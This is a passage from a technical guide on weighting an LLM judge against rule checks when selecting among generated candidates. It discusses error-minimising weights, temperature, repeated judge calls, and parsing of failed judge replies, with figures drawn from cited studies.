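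When every candidate passes every rule, σₕ is 0 and the judge's effective weight is 100% for any w above 0. Min–max rescaling then divides by zero, so the code needs to return one fixed value for all the candidates. More importantly, a builder who sets w = 0.5 may believe that the rules carry half the weight when they have no effect on most inputs, so it helps to log how often every candidate passes every rule. If the judge is wrong on those inputs, lowering w won't help, and the selector needs a rule that scores the candidates differently.

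### The weight that minimizes error

If the errors of the judge and the rules are known, there is a formula for the best weight. Treat s and h as two estimates of a candidate's true quality q, each correct on average:

s = q + eₛ and h = q + eₕ

The error of the weighted sum is weₛ + (1 − w)eₕ. Its variance is

V = w²σₛ² + (1 − w)²σₕ² + 2w(1 − w)c

In this formula σₛ and σₕ are the standard deviations of the *errors*, not of the scores as in the previous formula, and c is the covariance of the errors, which is positive if the judge and the rules tend to overrate the same candidates. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

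w = (σₕ² − c)/(σₛ² + σₕ² − 2c)

Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 0.2 for the judge and 0.4 for the rules. If the errors are uncorrelated, c = 0 and w = 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. If their correlation is 0.5, then c = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04 and w = 0.12/0.12 = 1. In that case the rules add nothing to the combined score, even though they contain information about quality.

| Correlation of errors | Best w | Error at best w | Error at w = 0.5 |
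|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.158 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.179 | 0.224 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.194 | 0.245 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.265 |

The judge alone has an error of 0.200, so an even split is no better in the first row and worse in the others. The first row might describe a length limit combined with a judge that scores long texts too high, since the two err in opposite directions.

*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) shows that the best weight lies between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which is 0.5 here. Above 0.5, the formula gives the rules a negative weight, so candidates score higher for failing them. A selector should therefore cap w at 1.

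The method comes from forecasting. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published it in 1969 in *The Combination of Forecasts*, collected in Granger (2001). They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to decide its weight. They argued against simply keeping the better forecast because the other one nearly always contains some useful independent information. The 0.5 row of the table shows that such information isn't always enough to make combining worthwhile.

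A builder with numerical quality ratings for past candidates can estimate w by regressing q − h on s − h, without an intercept. It makes sense to first subtract each input's averages from q, s and h, because an error that is the same for all of an input's candidates doesn't affect the choice but would distort the weight.

The formula makes two assumptions that are hard to meet. Both scores must be on the same scale as quality, which a rank score is not, and their errors must not depend on how good the candidate is. A pass-or-fail rule almost always breaks the second assumption, because it can't overrate a candidate that deserves the top score of 1. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that the size and overlap of the errors matter than for calculating a precise weight.

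### Setting weights by hand

The builder can use the switching point to set w without labels, by asking the shop's staff how many places in the judge's ranking one failed rule is worth. Suppose they answer that a missing returns link should outweigh one place but not two. With five replies and four rules, the first condition requires w below 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 and the second requires w above 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 0.33. Any value between these limits, such as 0.4, fits the staff's answer. If the answers for different rules conflict, the rules need different weights within h, or one of them should be a gate.

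### Equal weights

Equal weights work better than one might expect if the scores have similar spreads. Dawes compared them with weights fitted by regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce known results. The table shows how well each prediction correlated with the actual outcome.

| Group and outcome | People | Measures | Equal weights | Fitted, new people | Fitted, same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
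| Psychiatric patients, diagnosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students, grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Oregon students, staff ratings | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

For the Illinois students, the fitted weights did best on the people used to fit them, but worse than equal weights on new people. The regression had adjusted the weights to chance patterns in its sample, which is called *overfitting*. Fitted weights did better than equal weights on new people only for the patients, where there were 78 people for each measure. For the Oregon students, even random weights with the right sign averaged 0.39, about the same as the fitted ones.

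According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per measure to beat equal weights on new data. Equal weights do well partly because the result is not very sensitive to the exact weights. If s and h are uncorrelated and have equal spreads, the combined scores at w = 0.5 and w = 0.7 have a correlation of 0.93. That correlation falls to 0.82 if s and h have a correlation of −0.5, so the choice of w matters more when the judge tends to give high scores to candidates that the rules score low.

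Equal weights can also settle a dispute. Dawes reports that officials in Denver could not agree on how to weigh three properties of police ammunition: its power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman gave each a third of the weight and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three. But the two risks were almost perfectly correlated, so in effect a single property had two thirds of the weight. Similarly, if two rules catch the same defect, a rule score counts that defect twice.

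Forecasters have found much the same as Dawes. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and concludes that simple averages are hard to beat. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equally weighted combination came third for yearly data. Forecasters call this the *forecast combination puzzle*, because weights chosen to minimize error should do better.

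Claeskens and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty in the fitted weights. In the simplest case, where the fitted weight w is right on average and its error is independent of the scores, fitting adds the variance of w times the variance of s − h to the error of the combination. A fixed weight that misses the best one by d adds d² times the variance of s − h. So a fitted weight beats w = 0.5 only if its standard error is smaller than the distance between 0.5 and the best weight. If the best weight is 0.8, the standard error has to be below 0.3. If the best weight is 0.55, it has to be below 0.05, and w = 0.5 is probably the better choice.

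### Fitted weights and the labels they need

Fitting a single w takes few labels under good conditions. In the example with error spreads of 0.2 and 0.4 and no correlation, 20 independent observations give the regression estimate a standard error of about 0.09. Fitting a separate weight for each rule takes many more labels. A judge and four rules need five weights, which requires 75 to 100 observations at Dawes's ratio.

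Labeled examples should be counted by input, not by candidate, because candidates for the same input share its difficulties. Saad-Falcon and colleagues generated 100 answers to each question in four collections of mathematics and knowledge questions, then combined the scores of 33 LLM judges and reward models. With labels for every question, fitted weights beat a plain average by a mean of 7.8 points and by as much as 11.2. This is a best case, because they fitted and tested the weights on the same questions.

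With labels for only 1% of the questions, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. In one collection of 500 mathematics problems, a standard regression fitted to 5 labelled problems picked a correct answer for 70.5% of the problems, whereas taking the first answer would have been right for 78.0%. Five problems were clearly too few, even if all 100 answers to each had labels. That would give about 15 labelled answers for each of the 33 weights, which nominally meets Dawes's ratio.

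An equally weighted average of the top ten reward models in a public ranking was right 69.1% of the time, barely more often than the first answer (68.4%) and less often than the top reward model alone (72.7%). This doesn't necessarily contradict Dawes, because people had picked Dawes's measures expecting each to help. The accuracy of the 33 scorers differed by up to 37.5 points. Averaging only the best scorers gained 3.6 points over averaging all of them, nearly half the gain from fitted weights. For a selector, discarding bad rules is likely to help more than fine-tuning the weights of good ones.

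#### Estimating weights from agreement

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also propose a system, Weaver, that weights scorers using very few labels. Weaver turns each score into a pass or fail and measures how often each pair of scorers agrees. If the scorers err independently, two accurate ones will agree more often than two poor ones, so Weaver can estimate each scorer's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. It still needs a few labelled questions to estimate what share of the answers is correct and to set the pass marks. Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 91.9% for a perfect selector. It gained between 2.4 and 10.1 points over a plain average of the same scorers.

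Dropping scorers that gave nearly every answer the same verdict raised the average from 79.4% to 85.2% in one comparison.

The method doesn't work for a selector with one judge and one rule. Each has two unknown accuracies, one for good candidates and one for bad, which makes four unknowns. The verdicts give only three independent frequencies: how often the judge passes a candidate, how often the rule does, and how often both do. At least three scorers are needed, and most must be better than chance. Scorers that agree when they are wrong also look more accurate than they are. This is a concern with several LLM judges, because their errors tend to overlap.

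### A procedure for choosing w

A builder doesn't need most of this machinery to get a reasonable weight.

1. Turn essential and reliable rules into gates, and take rules that nearly every candidate passes out of the rule score.
2. Put both scores on a fixed scale with similar spreads.
3. Start with w = 0.5, or with a value from the question about failed rules and ranks.
4. Have an editor pick the best candidate for 100 or more inputs, without seeing the scores.
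5. Try values of w from 0 to 1 and record, for each, how often the selector makes the editor's choice and how many winners change from one value to the next.
6. Choose a value from a range where agreement is high and few winners change, then check it on inputs that played no part in the choice.

Step 5 costs almost nothing, because the selector can reuse the stored scores without calling the judge again. Suppose the shop does this with 200 inputs and gets these results:

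| w | Editor's choice selected | Winners changed from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 118 | – |
| 0.4 | 124 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 127 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 126 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 128 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 115 | 34 |

A w of 0.55 is a better choice than 0.7, even though 0.7 has the highest count. That count is only one higher than at 0.5, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only 6 winners change between 0.5 and 0.6, compared with 25 between 0.6 and 0.7 and 34 between 0.7 and 0.8, so at 0.55 few winners will change if the judge's scores shift a little after an update. A lower w also limits the damage if the judge reverses its ranking. The training experiment by Tao and colleagues also supports a middle value, since the middle of its three weights did slightly better than either extreme.

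If the winners keep changing at every step, the judge and the rules disagree on many inputs. Reading 20 or 30 of those inputs will usually be more useful than further tuning. They may show that one rule is wrong, or that the judge's instructions leave out something the editor cares about.

The weight also needs rechecking when the generator changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker, used without reference answers, that caught 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% as the generator became stronger. A weight fitted to the weaker generator would have given that checker far too much influence over the stronger generator's answers.

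## Sampling temperature and repeated judgments

An LLM judge may give the same candidate a different score each time it is called. A builder can reduce this variation by lowering the judge's temperature, or by calling the judge several times and combining the scores. Neither method corrects a judge that consistently scores the wrong candidate higher.

### What temperature does to a verdict

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a number called a *logit*, which is higher for likelier tokens. Suppose the judge answers with a single token, such as "A" or "B". The probability of verdict i is then

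pᵢ = exp(aᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ/T)

where aᵢ is the logit of verdict i, T is the temperature and the sum covers all possible verdicts. Dividing by T stretches or shrinks the gaps between the logits without changing their order, so the likeliest verdict stays the likeliest at every temperature. With only two verdicts whose logits differ by d, the likelier one has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)). The table gives the results for a difference of 1.

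| T | Probability of the likelier verdict | Probability that two calls agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

A low temperature makes the judge repeat its most probable verdict, whether that verdict is right or wrong. In the bridge example, if the logit for the false title C is 1 higher than the logit for A, the judge picks A on 27% of calls at T = 1 but almost never at T = 0.1.

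Over many inputs, a low temperature still helps a judge that gives the better candidate the higher logit more often than not. Suppose the logits differ by 1 on each of 100 pairs, and the better candidate has the higher logit in 70 of them. The judge will pick the better candidate about 59 times at T = 1 and 70 times at a very low temperature. The benefit is smaller when the logit gaps are large, because the judge then rarely picks the candidate with the lower logit even at T = 1.

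The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. Software handles that setting by always choosing the most likely token.

### Reasoning before the verdict

The formula describes a single token. If the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, temperature affects every token of that reasoning, and the verdict depends on the reasoning. A low temperature then favours the most likely line of reasoning, which may not lead to the most likely verdict.

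Suppose a judge can open its assessment in four ways. One opening has a probability of 0.4 at T = 1 and always leads to verdict A. The other three have a probability of 0.2 each and always lead to verdict B. At T = 1, the judge picks B on 60% of calls. At T = 0, it always uses the most likely opening, so it always picks A. Lowering the temperature therefore reverses the judge's usual verdict, which can't happen when the verdict is a single token.

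When a judge reasons before answering, its answer at T = 0 comes from one sample of its reasoning, chosen by a fixed procedure, and isn't necessarily the verdict the judge would reach most often.

### Measured effects of temperature

*The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the temperature experiments. It used 350 pairs of chat answers with human verdicts from MT-Bench and 150 pairs of answers to exam questions from MMLU-Pro. The exam pairs had no human verdicts, so GPT-5.4 supplied the reference labels after seeing the correct answers. The judges compared the answers in pairs, scored each one separately from 1 to 10, or compared them with a reference answer available. Each method had one prompt that asked only for a verdict and another that asked for a brief explanation first.

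Li and colleagues ran every combination ten times at each of six temperatures from 0.01 to 3, making 180,000 calls per judge. They measured consistency as the share of successive runs that gave the same verdict. The table shows the results for Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, comparing the MT-Bench answers in pairs.

| Prompt | T | Agreement with people | Consistency | Format errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
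| Verdict only | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Verdict only | 1 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Verdict only | 3 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Reasoning first | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Reasoning first | 1 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Reasoning first | 3 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 1, the range most builders would consider, made almost no difference to how often the judges agreed with people and made them slightly less consistent. At a temperature of 3, the judge that gave only a verdict was clearly less consistent but still agreed with people nearly as often, while the judge that reasoned first failed to return a usable verdict on more than a third of calls.

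The drop in agreement at T = 3 probably understates the harm. The paper's formula counts a missing verdict as a disagreement. With 37% of verdicts missing, an agreement of 0.53 would then require 84% of the remaining verdicts to match the human choice, far more than at any other setting. The agreement figures therefore seem to cover only readable verdicts, in which case only about a third of all calls at T = 3 returned a verdict that matched the human choice.

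Even at a temperature of 0.01, a quarter of the same judge's replies on the exam questions had format errors when it reasoned before answering. Gemma 3 27B, the other main judge, had almost none at that temperature, so the failures depended heavily on the model.

Separate scoring was more sensitive to temperature than direct comparison. At T = 1, both judges had a consistency of 0.87 on MT-Bench when they scored the answers separately, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 when they compared the answers directly. This is unsurprising because both scores can change, and a shift of one point is enough to create or break a tie. A selector that scores candidates one at a time therefore has more to gain from a low temperature or repeated calls.

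These consistency figures may be higher than a builder would see with other settings, because Li and colleagues also set *top-p* to 0.95. This setting limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability, so if one verdict has more than 95%, the judge always returns it.

They suggest that high temperatures make a judge more thorough, but their evidence is a handful of transcripts in which the judge wrote longer analyses. Agreement with people did not rise with temperature in the table above. They also propose using one high-temperature call to judge and one low-temperature call to correct the format, but did not test this. There is little reason to set a judge's temperature above 1.

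#### Close calls and scores

Temperature matters more when the candidates are close. On the 29 pairs of similar answers in Yagubyan's study, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from the majority at temperature 1, compared with 2.8% at temperature 0. For GPT-4.1-mini, the share fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and on one question half the verdicts still differed from the majority at temperature 0. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from shuffling the order of the answers.

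The effect of temperature on scores also depends on the model. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score answers from a company's chatbot from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times each at T = 0 and T = 1. At T = 0, the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores almost disappeared, and both GPT-4o models became steadier. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed, though Haiku's completeness scores varied more at T = 0 than at T = 1. Average scores hardly changed for any model. The data are private and cover few questions, so the differences between model families need confirmation.

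More variable scores don't always change the ranking. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate 30 responses for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The judge rated each response five times at each temperature.

| T | Average standard deviation of a response's scores | Rank correlation with intended level |
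|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.884 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.893 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.881 |

The spread grew about fifteenfold, while the ranking was just as accurate. However, the test was easy because the responses came from three widely separated levels, from hostile to extremely flattering, and Bohacek and colleagues ranked them by the average of five scores. A single score would be less reliable, especially for five good titles that differ by a point or less.

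#### Order effects remain

Lowering the temperature does little to reduce a judge's sensitivity to the order of the candidates. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs drawn from six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders, and counted the pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted. In the harder of its two collections, all six answers came from one model, as they often do in a selector.

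| Judge | Answers | Conflicts at T = 0.1 | Conflicts at T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | from different models | 12.3% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | from one model | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | from different models | 16.0% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | from one model | 40.5% | 41.5% |

If sampling had caused most of these conflicts, far fewer would have occurred at T = 0.1. When a verdict changes after the candidates swap places, a builder should therefore vary the order, as described earlier, instead of adjusting the temperature.

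### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Ayyagari's repeated comparisons showed that a hosted model can return different verdicts for identical requests, even at T = 0. The likely cause is the way computers round numbers. Yagubyan suggests this explanation, as does Lail (2026) in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, but neither tests it.

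A computer stores most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the computer rounds the 1 away. Subtracting 10¹⁶ from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1. A language model computes each logit from a very large number of additions, usually at lower precision.

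A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches to save time. The batch size can change how the hardware splits up sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. The same request can therefore get slightly different logits when the servers are busy than when they are quiet.

A tiny difference in token probabilities is harmless when one token is much more likely than the rest. When the top two are nearly tied, it can reverse their order, and T = 0 then selects the new top token. If the judge reasons before giving its verdict, one changed word early on can also change the rest of the text. The remaining variation is therefore greatest on close calls, and the judge's longer answers are more prone to it.

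Fixing the random seed, so that a program draws the same "random" numbers each time, doesn't prevent this kind of variation, because the logits have changed. A provider may also update a model without changing its name. If a product must always make the same choice for the same input, the selector should store the first result and reuse it, though that result may still be wrong.

### Models that do not accept a temperature

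With many recent models, a builder can't lower the temperature. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models accept only the default temperature. According to OpenAI's, GPT-5 models reject a custom temperature while reasoning. Lail could vary GPT-5.4's temperature because reasoning was switched off. Gemini models have accepted a custom temperature, but Google's guide to Gemini 3 recommends keeping the default of 1 and warns that lower values can cause repetition or weaker reasoning.

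Replacing the judge with a newer model can break a selector if the code still sends a temperature of 0, because the provider may reject every request. A selector with a fallback will then keep returning candidates without using the judge, and the failure may go unnoticed. Some client libraries can also be set to drop unsupported settings without an error, so the judge runs at its default temperature even though the configuration file sets it to 0.

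Sending one test request with the exact model name and settings reveals the first problem. The second is visible in the request that actually reaches the provider, so the builder should log that request. When the temperature is fixed, the only way left to reduce random variation is to make several calls.

### Combining several calls

The simplest method is a majority vote. If each call picks the judge's favoured verdict with probability p, and the calls are independent, the majority of three calls picks it with probability

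p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers three matching votes and the second covers two out of three. With p = 0.73, a majority of three gives 0.82 and a majority of five gives 0.88.

Voting over five calls at T = 1 therefore gives as steady a verdict as one call at T = 0.5 in the earlier table. If the judge returns a single token and accepts a temperature, lowering the temperature steadies the verdict with fewer calls. Voting is worth the extra calls when the builder can't change the temperature, or when the judge reasons first, because the votes then sample several lines of reasoning.

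Majority voting, like a low temperature, makes the judge's most likely verdict more frequent, even if that verdict is wrong. When the judge picks the better candidate on only 27% of calls, a majority of three picks it 18% of the time and a majority of five 12%. Calls to the same judge with the same prompt share systematic errors, which more votes can't remove.

Yagubyan also tested a reworded prompt with the same meaning on ten of the questions, using two judges. The majority verdict from 20 calls changed for 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs, so a large majority can reflect the wording of one prompt. Splitting the calls between two wordings, and between different candidate orders, covers more sources of error than repeating one request.

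The selector can save calls by stopping once the remaining votes can't change the result. For a majority of three, it makes two calls and adds a third only if they disagree. With p = 0.73, this takes 2.4 calls on average.

#### Majority, mean or median

A majority suits verdicts such as "A" or "B". For scores, the mean usually works best because it can separate candidates that would tie on a single call. Suppose the judge gives two replies these scores at T = 1:

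| Reply | Score of 6 | Score of 7 | Score of 8 | Score of 9 | Mean | Score at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 40% | 35% | 25% | 7.85 | 7 |
| Second | 30% | 70% | – | – | 6.70 | 7 |

At T = 0, both replies always score 7, so the selector can't separate them. Averaging several calls at T = 1 will usually put the first reply ahead. In this case, the variation between calls contains information about how the judge rates each reply, and a temperature of 0 discards it.

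Taking the median of repeated scores protects against an occasional extreme score. If one reply gets 8, 8 and 2 and another gets 7, 7 and 7, the first has the higher median but the second has the higher mean. The median is a sensible choice if the 2 came from a misreading, but the judge may have given the 2 because it noticed a serious error that it missed on the other two calls. The median of an odd number of whole-number scores is also a whole number, so using it brings back many of the ties that averaging removes.

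For rankings, the selector can average each candidate's ranks or its values of s. Whichever method it uses, it should keep the individual results, because their spread shows how uncertain the judge was.

#### How many calls are enough

Averaging k independent scores gives a result whose standard deviation is that of a single score divided by √k. On the ten-point scale in Yagubyan's study, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, larger than the average gap between the two answers in a pair (0.19 for one judge and 0.36 for the other). Averaging four calls would reduce the standard deviation to 0.30, and averaging nine would reduce it to 0.20.

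Yagubyan measured how often a small number of pairwise judge calls reproduced the majority verdict of 50 calls. A single call matched it 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about 3 calls, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 calls.

Those numbers are better suited to a benchmark, where each verdict must be defensible, than to a selector. If two replies are so close that the judge needs 15 calls to produce a stable verdict, either reply may be acceptable, and a rule can choose between them without more judge calls. But an unstable verdict doesn't prove that the candidates are equally good. The verdict may also switch between a true title and a false one because the judge has trouble spotting the error, in which case a better prompt or a rule would help more than extra votes.

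### Measured gains and costs

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles. They compared a single run, the majority vote of three runs, and a run without sampling, which always takes the most likely token. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

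| Judge | Single run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

For every judge, the majority of three calls was more accurate than either a single sampled run or a run with sampling turned off, by a modest 1.2 to 3.0 points. Turning off sampling lowered accuracy by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points compared with an average single run. These losses are no larger than the normal variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion that turning off sampling harms accuracy. A fairer reading is that it made the judgments repeatable without improving accuracy.

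Judges often gave different verdicts when run three times on the same case. On MT-Bench conversations, even the most consistent of the three judges, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. On average, two of its runs therefore agreed at most about 74% of the time.

Lail, who works for a company that sells evaluation software, reports larger gains from averaging scores. GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions scored four answers, one of them correct, to each of about 1,750 prompts in the RewardBench 2 collection. Scores ran from 1 to 10, the temperature was 1, and a choice counted as correct only if the correct answer scored higher than the other three. In some runs, the judge's prompt included a sentence on what to focus on, such as factual accuracy or valid mathematical reasoning.

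| Judge | Calls per answer | Accuracy | Cost relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with added criterion | 1 | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with added criterion | 8 | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini with added criterion | 8 | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1 | 52.3% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 71.4% | 0.4 |

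The middle-sized model was the best value. With eight calls and the added criterion, it matched eight calls to the full model at about a quarter of the cost. The criterion added almost nothing to the cost, so a builder should improve the judge's instructions before paying for repeated calls.

Most of the gain came from the first few calls to the full model, with three raising accuracy to 78.4% and five to 80.1%. Eight calls cost five times as much as one, not eight, because Lail requested all eight answers together and paid for the input only once. On the same basis, three would cost about 2.1 times as much as one. A provider that doesn't offer this option charges for the input again on every call, unless it discounts repeated text.

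Much of the gain from eight calls would disappear in a selector that already breaks ties. Ties, which counted as errors, fell from 353 prompts with one call to 77 with eight. Outright wins for a wrong answer rose from about 136 to 243, because some former ties went to the wrong answer. If every tie was between the right answer and one other, breaking ties at random would give about 82% accuracy with one call and 84% with eight, a gain of about 2 points rather than 9.8. The gain would be larger if many ties involved more answers or left out the right one. A builder should therefore compare eight calls with one call plus a good tie-breaking rule before paying for the extra calls.

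The temperature results fit the idea that averaging recovers information from the judge's variation. With one call, GPT-5.4's accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% at all four temperatures from 0 to 1. Averaging eight calls raised it by 4.6 points at T = 0 and by 9.8 points at T = 1. A temperature near 1 therefore suits a builder who averages scores, while one who makes a single call loses little by lowering it. The gain at T = 0 also shows that the judge's scores varied between calls even at that setting.

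Lail tried to save money by making more calls only for answers whose scores varied. This reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the basic cost, which is worse than eight calls to the smaller model at 1.2 times. The spread of an answer's scores correlated only weakly (−0.13) with whether the choice was correct.

Accuracy was lowest on prompts with explicit formatting requirements, where GPT-5.4 chose correctly 34.0% of the time with one call and 44.7% with eight. A rule that counts words or checks for a required heading would settle many of these cases exactly.

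#### When a steadier judge is no better

Calling a judge repeatedly will not help if its ranking has little to do with quality. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark university physics work that people had already marked. On structured questions, the correlation between the models' marks and the human marks was above 0.6. For 55 sets of essays, it was near zero, even when the models had seen marked examples.

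The examples brought the models' average mark close to the human average, and the marks became less spread out than the human markers'. A builder who looked only at the average and the spread might conclude that the judge had improved. Averaging more calls to such a judge would make the ranking steadier but still unrelated to quality.

### Random variation in the combined score

In a weighted sum, multiplying the judge score by w also multiplies its run-to-run standard deviation by w. The rules add no variation, so if the judge score has a standard deviation of 0.10 and w = 0.7, the combined score has a standard deviation of 0.07.

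How much variation in the judge's scores affects the choice depends on how far apart the candidates are on the rules. In the lamp example, the raw judge scores were 0.90 for B, 0.88 for A and 0.84 for C. Suppose these are long-run averages and each score varies from call to call in a roughly normal way, with a standard deviation of 0.06, similar to Yagubyan's figure. The judge alone then puts B above A on only 59% of calls. In the weighted sum at w = 0.7, A leads B by an average of 0.136 because it passes two more rules, and it ranks above B on about 99% of calls.

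Lowering the judge's weight w doesn't make the ranking of two candidates with the same rule score more consistent. A and C both pass all four rules, so lowering w shrinks the judge's preference for A and the random variation by the same factor. A scores above C on 68% of calls at any w above 0, and averaging four calls raises that to 83%. Extra calls are therefore most useful when the leading candidates have the same rule score.

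Ranks can turn a small variation into a large change in the combined score. With the rank-based scores and w = 0.7, B beats A by 0.85 to 0.825. If the judge reverses their order on the next call, A beats B by 1.00 to 0.675. Each reversal moves A's lead by 0.35, even if the judge scores the two replies almost equally.

For this reason, the selector should average the judge scores before adding the rules, rather than pick a winner on each call and take a vote. Suppose reply A has the better rule score, but the judge ranks B first and A second on 73% of calls, and the reverse on the others. A vote over five complete selections then selects B 88% of the time. With averaging, B wins only if the judge puts it first on all five calls, which happens 21% of the time. This is because the average reflects the judge's uncertainty between the two replies, which a vote on the winners discards, so A's better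 rule score can decide the result.

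## What to do when the judge returns nothing usable

A selector needs a plan for the times when the judge refuses, times out or leaves out a candidate:

1. Check that the ranking contains every candidate exactly once and nothing else.
2. If it doesn't, ask the judge once more.
3. If the result is still incomplete, use it only if the missing candidate could not change the winner.
4. Otherwise, ignore the judge for the whole group. Choose by the rules, with a fixed tie-break, or use a default candidate.
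5. Record which of these paths led to the choice.
6. If a bad choice could do serious harm, send the case to a person or return nothing.

### How often judges fail

Unusable output is rare when a capable model gives a short answer in a simple format. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a judge graded answers to cybersecurity questions, and at least 99.99% of its 486,620 replies were valid JSON. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports no unusable replies among 72,620, although its parser ignored any text around the JSON.

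Unusable replies are more common with complicated prompts and smaller models. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models and kept the 12 most suitable as judges. Most of these formatted about 99% of their replies correctly. On a set of jailbreak attempts, however, a step-by-step prompt lowered that rate to 74–85% for models with up to 32 billion parameters.

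Long lists also cause failures. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) used a vision-language model to rank photos by how likely they were to show a given person. The table shows the setting with the most failures.

| Candidates | Invalid first reply | Still invalid after up to two corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
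| 16 | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 22.6% | 1.7% |
| 40 | 34.6% | 2.6% |

Even on lists of at most six photos, about 8.5% of a different model's first replies were invalid, compared with 0.35% for the main judge. A builder therefore needs to measure the rate of invalid replies with the exact model, prompt and list length that the selector will use.

### Checking the reply

One line of Python, `sorted(ranking) == sorted(labels)`, checks that a ranking includes every label exactly once. Counting the entries isn't enough, because "A, D, B, A" has four entries, as many as the original bridge titles, but repeats A and omits C. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) found that over 97 searches, ChatGPT left out 153 passages and repeated 14, while GPT-4 left out only one. *RankLLM* (2025), a software package for ranking search results, counts wrong formats, repetitions and missing documents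 separately, which makes the cause easier to find.

The judge should return short labels, and the selector should look up the matching text. If the judge returns whole titles, it may change a word while copying, and the site could publish a title that nobody checked.

A parser can be too strict about formatting. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a parser rejected 211 of 612 replies because the judge had wrapped its JSON in Markdown code fences. It rejected 188 of 306 replies under one version of the instructions and 23 of 306 under another. Removing the fences before parsing avoids this problem.

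The parser should still be strict about the verdict itself, because guessing at an unreadable one would invent a judgment. Several of Biskupski and Kleber's judges answered "somewhat_similar" when the only options were similar and not similar. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) lists other unreadable replies, including scores written in words, numbers outside the scale, ranges such as "6–7", and replies cut off by the length limit before the score.

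Enforcing the output format through the provider's interface nearly eliminated Ayyagari's missing verdicts. It also reduced format errors to almost zero in *Likert or Not* (2025), a study of ranking search results with language models. The selector still has to check the content, because Katzy and colleagues found empty fields inside valid JSON.

### Asking once more

The second request should depend on what went wrong.

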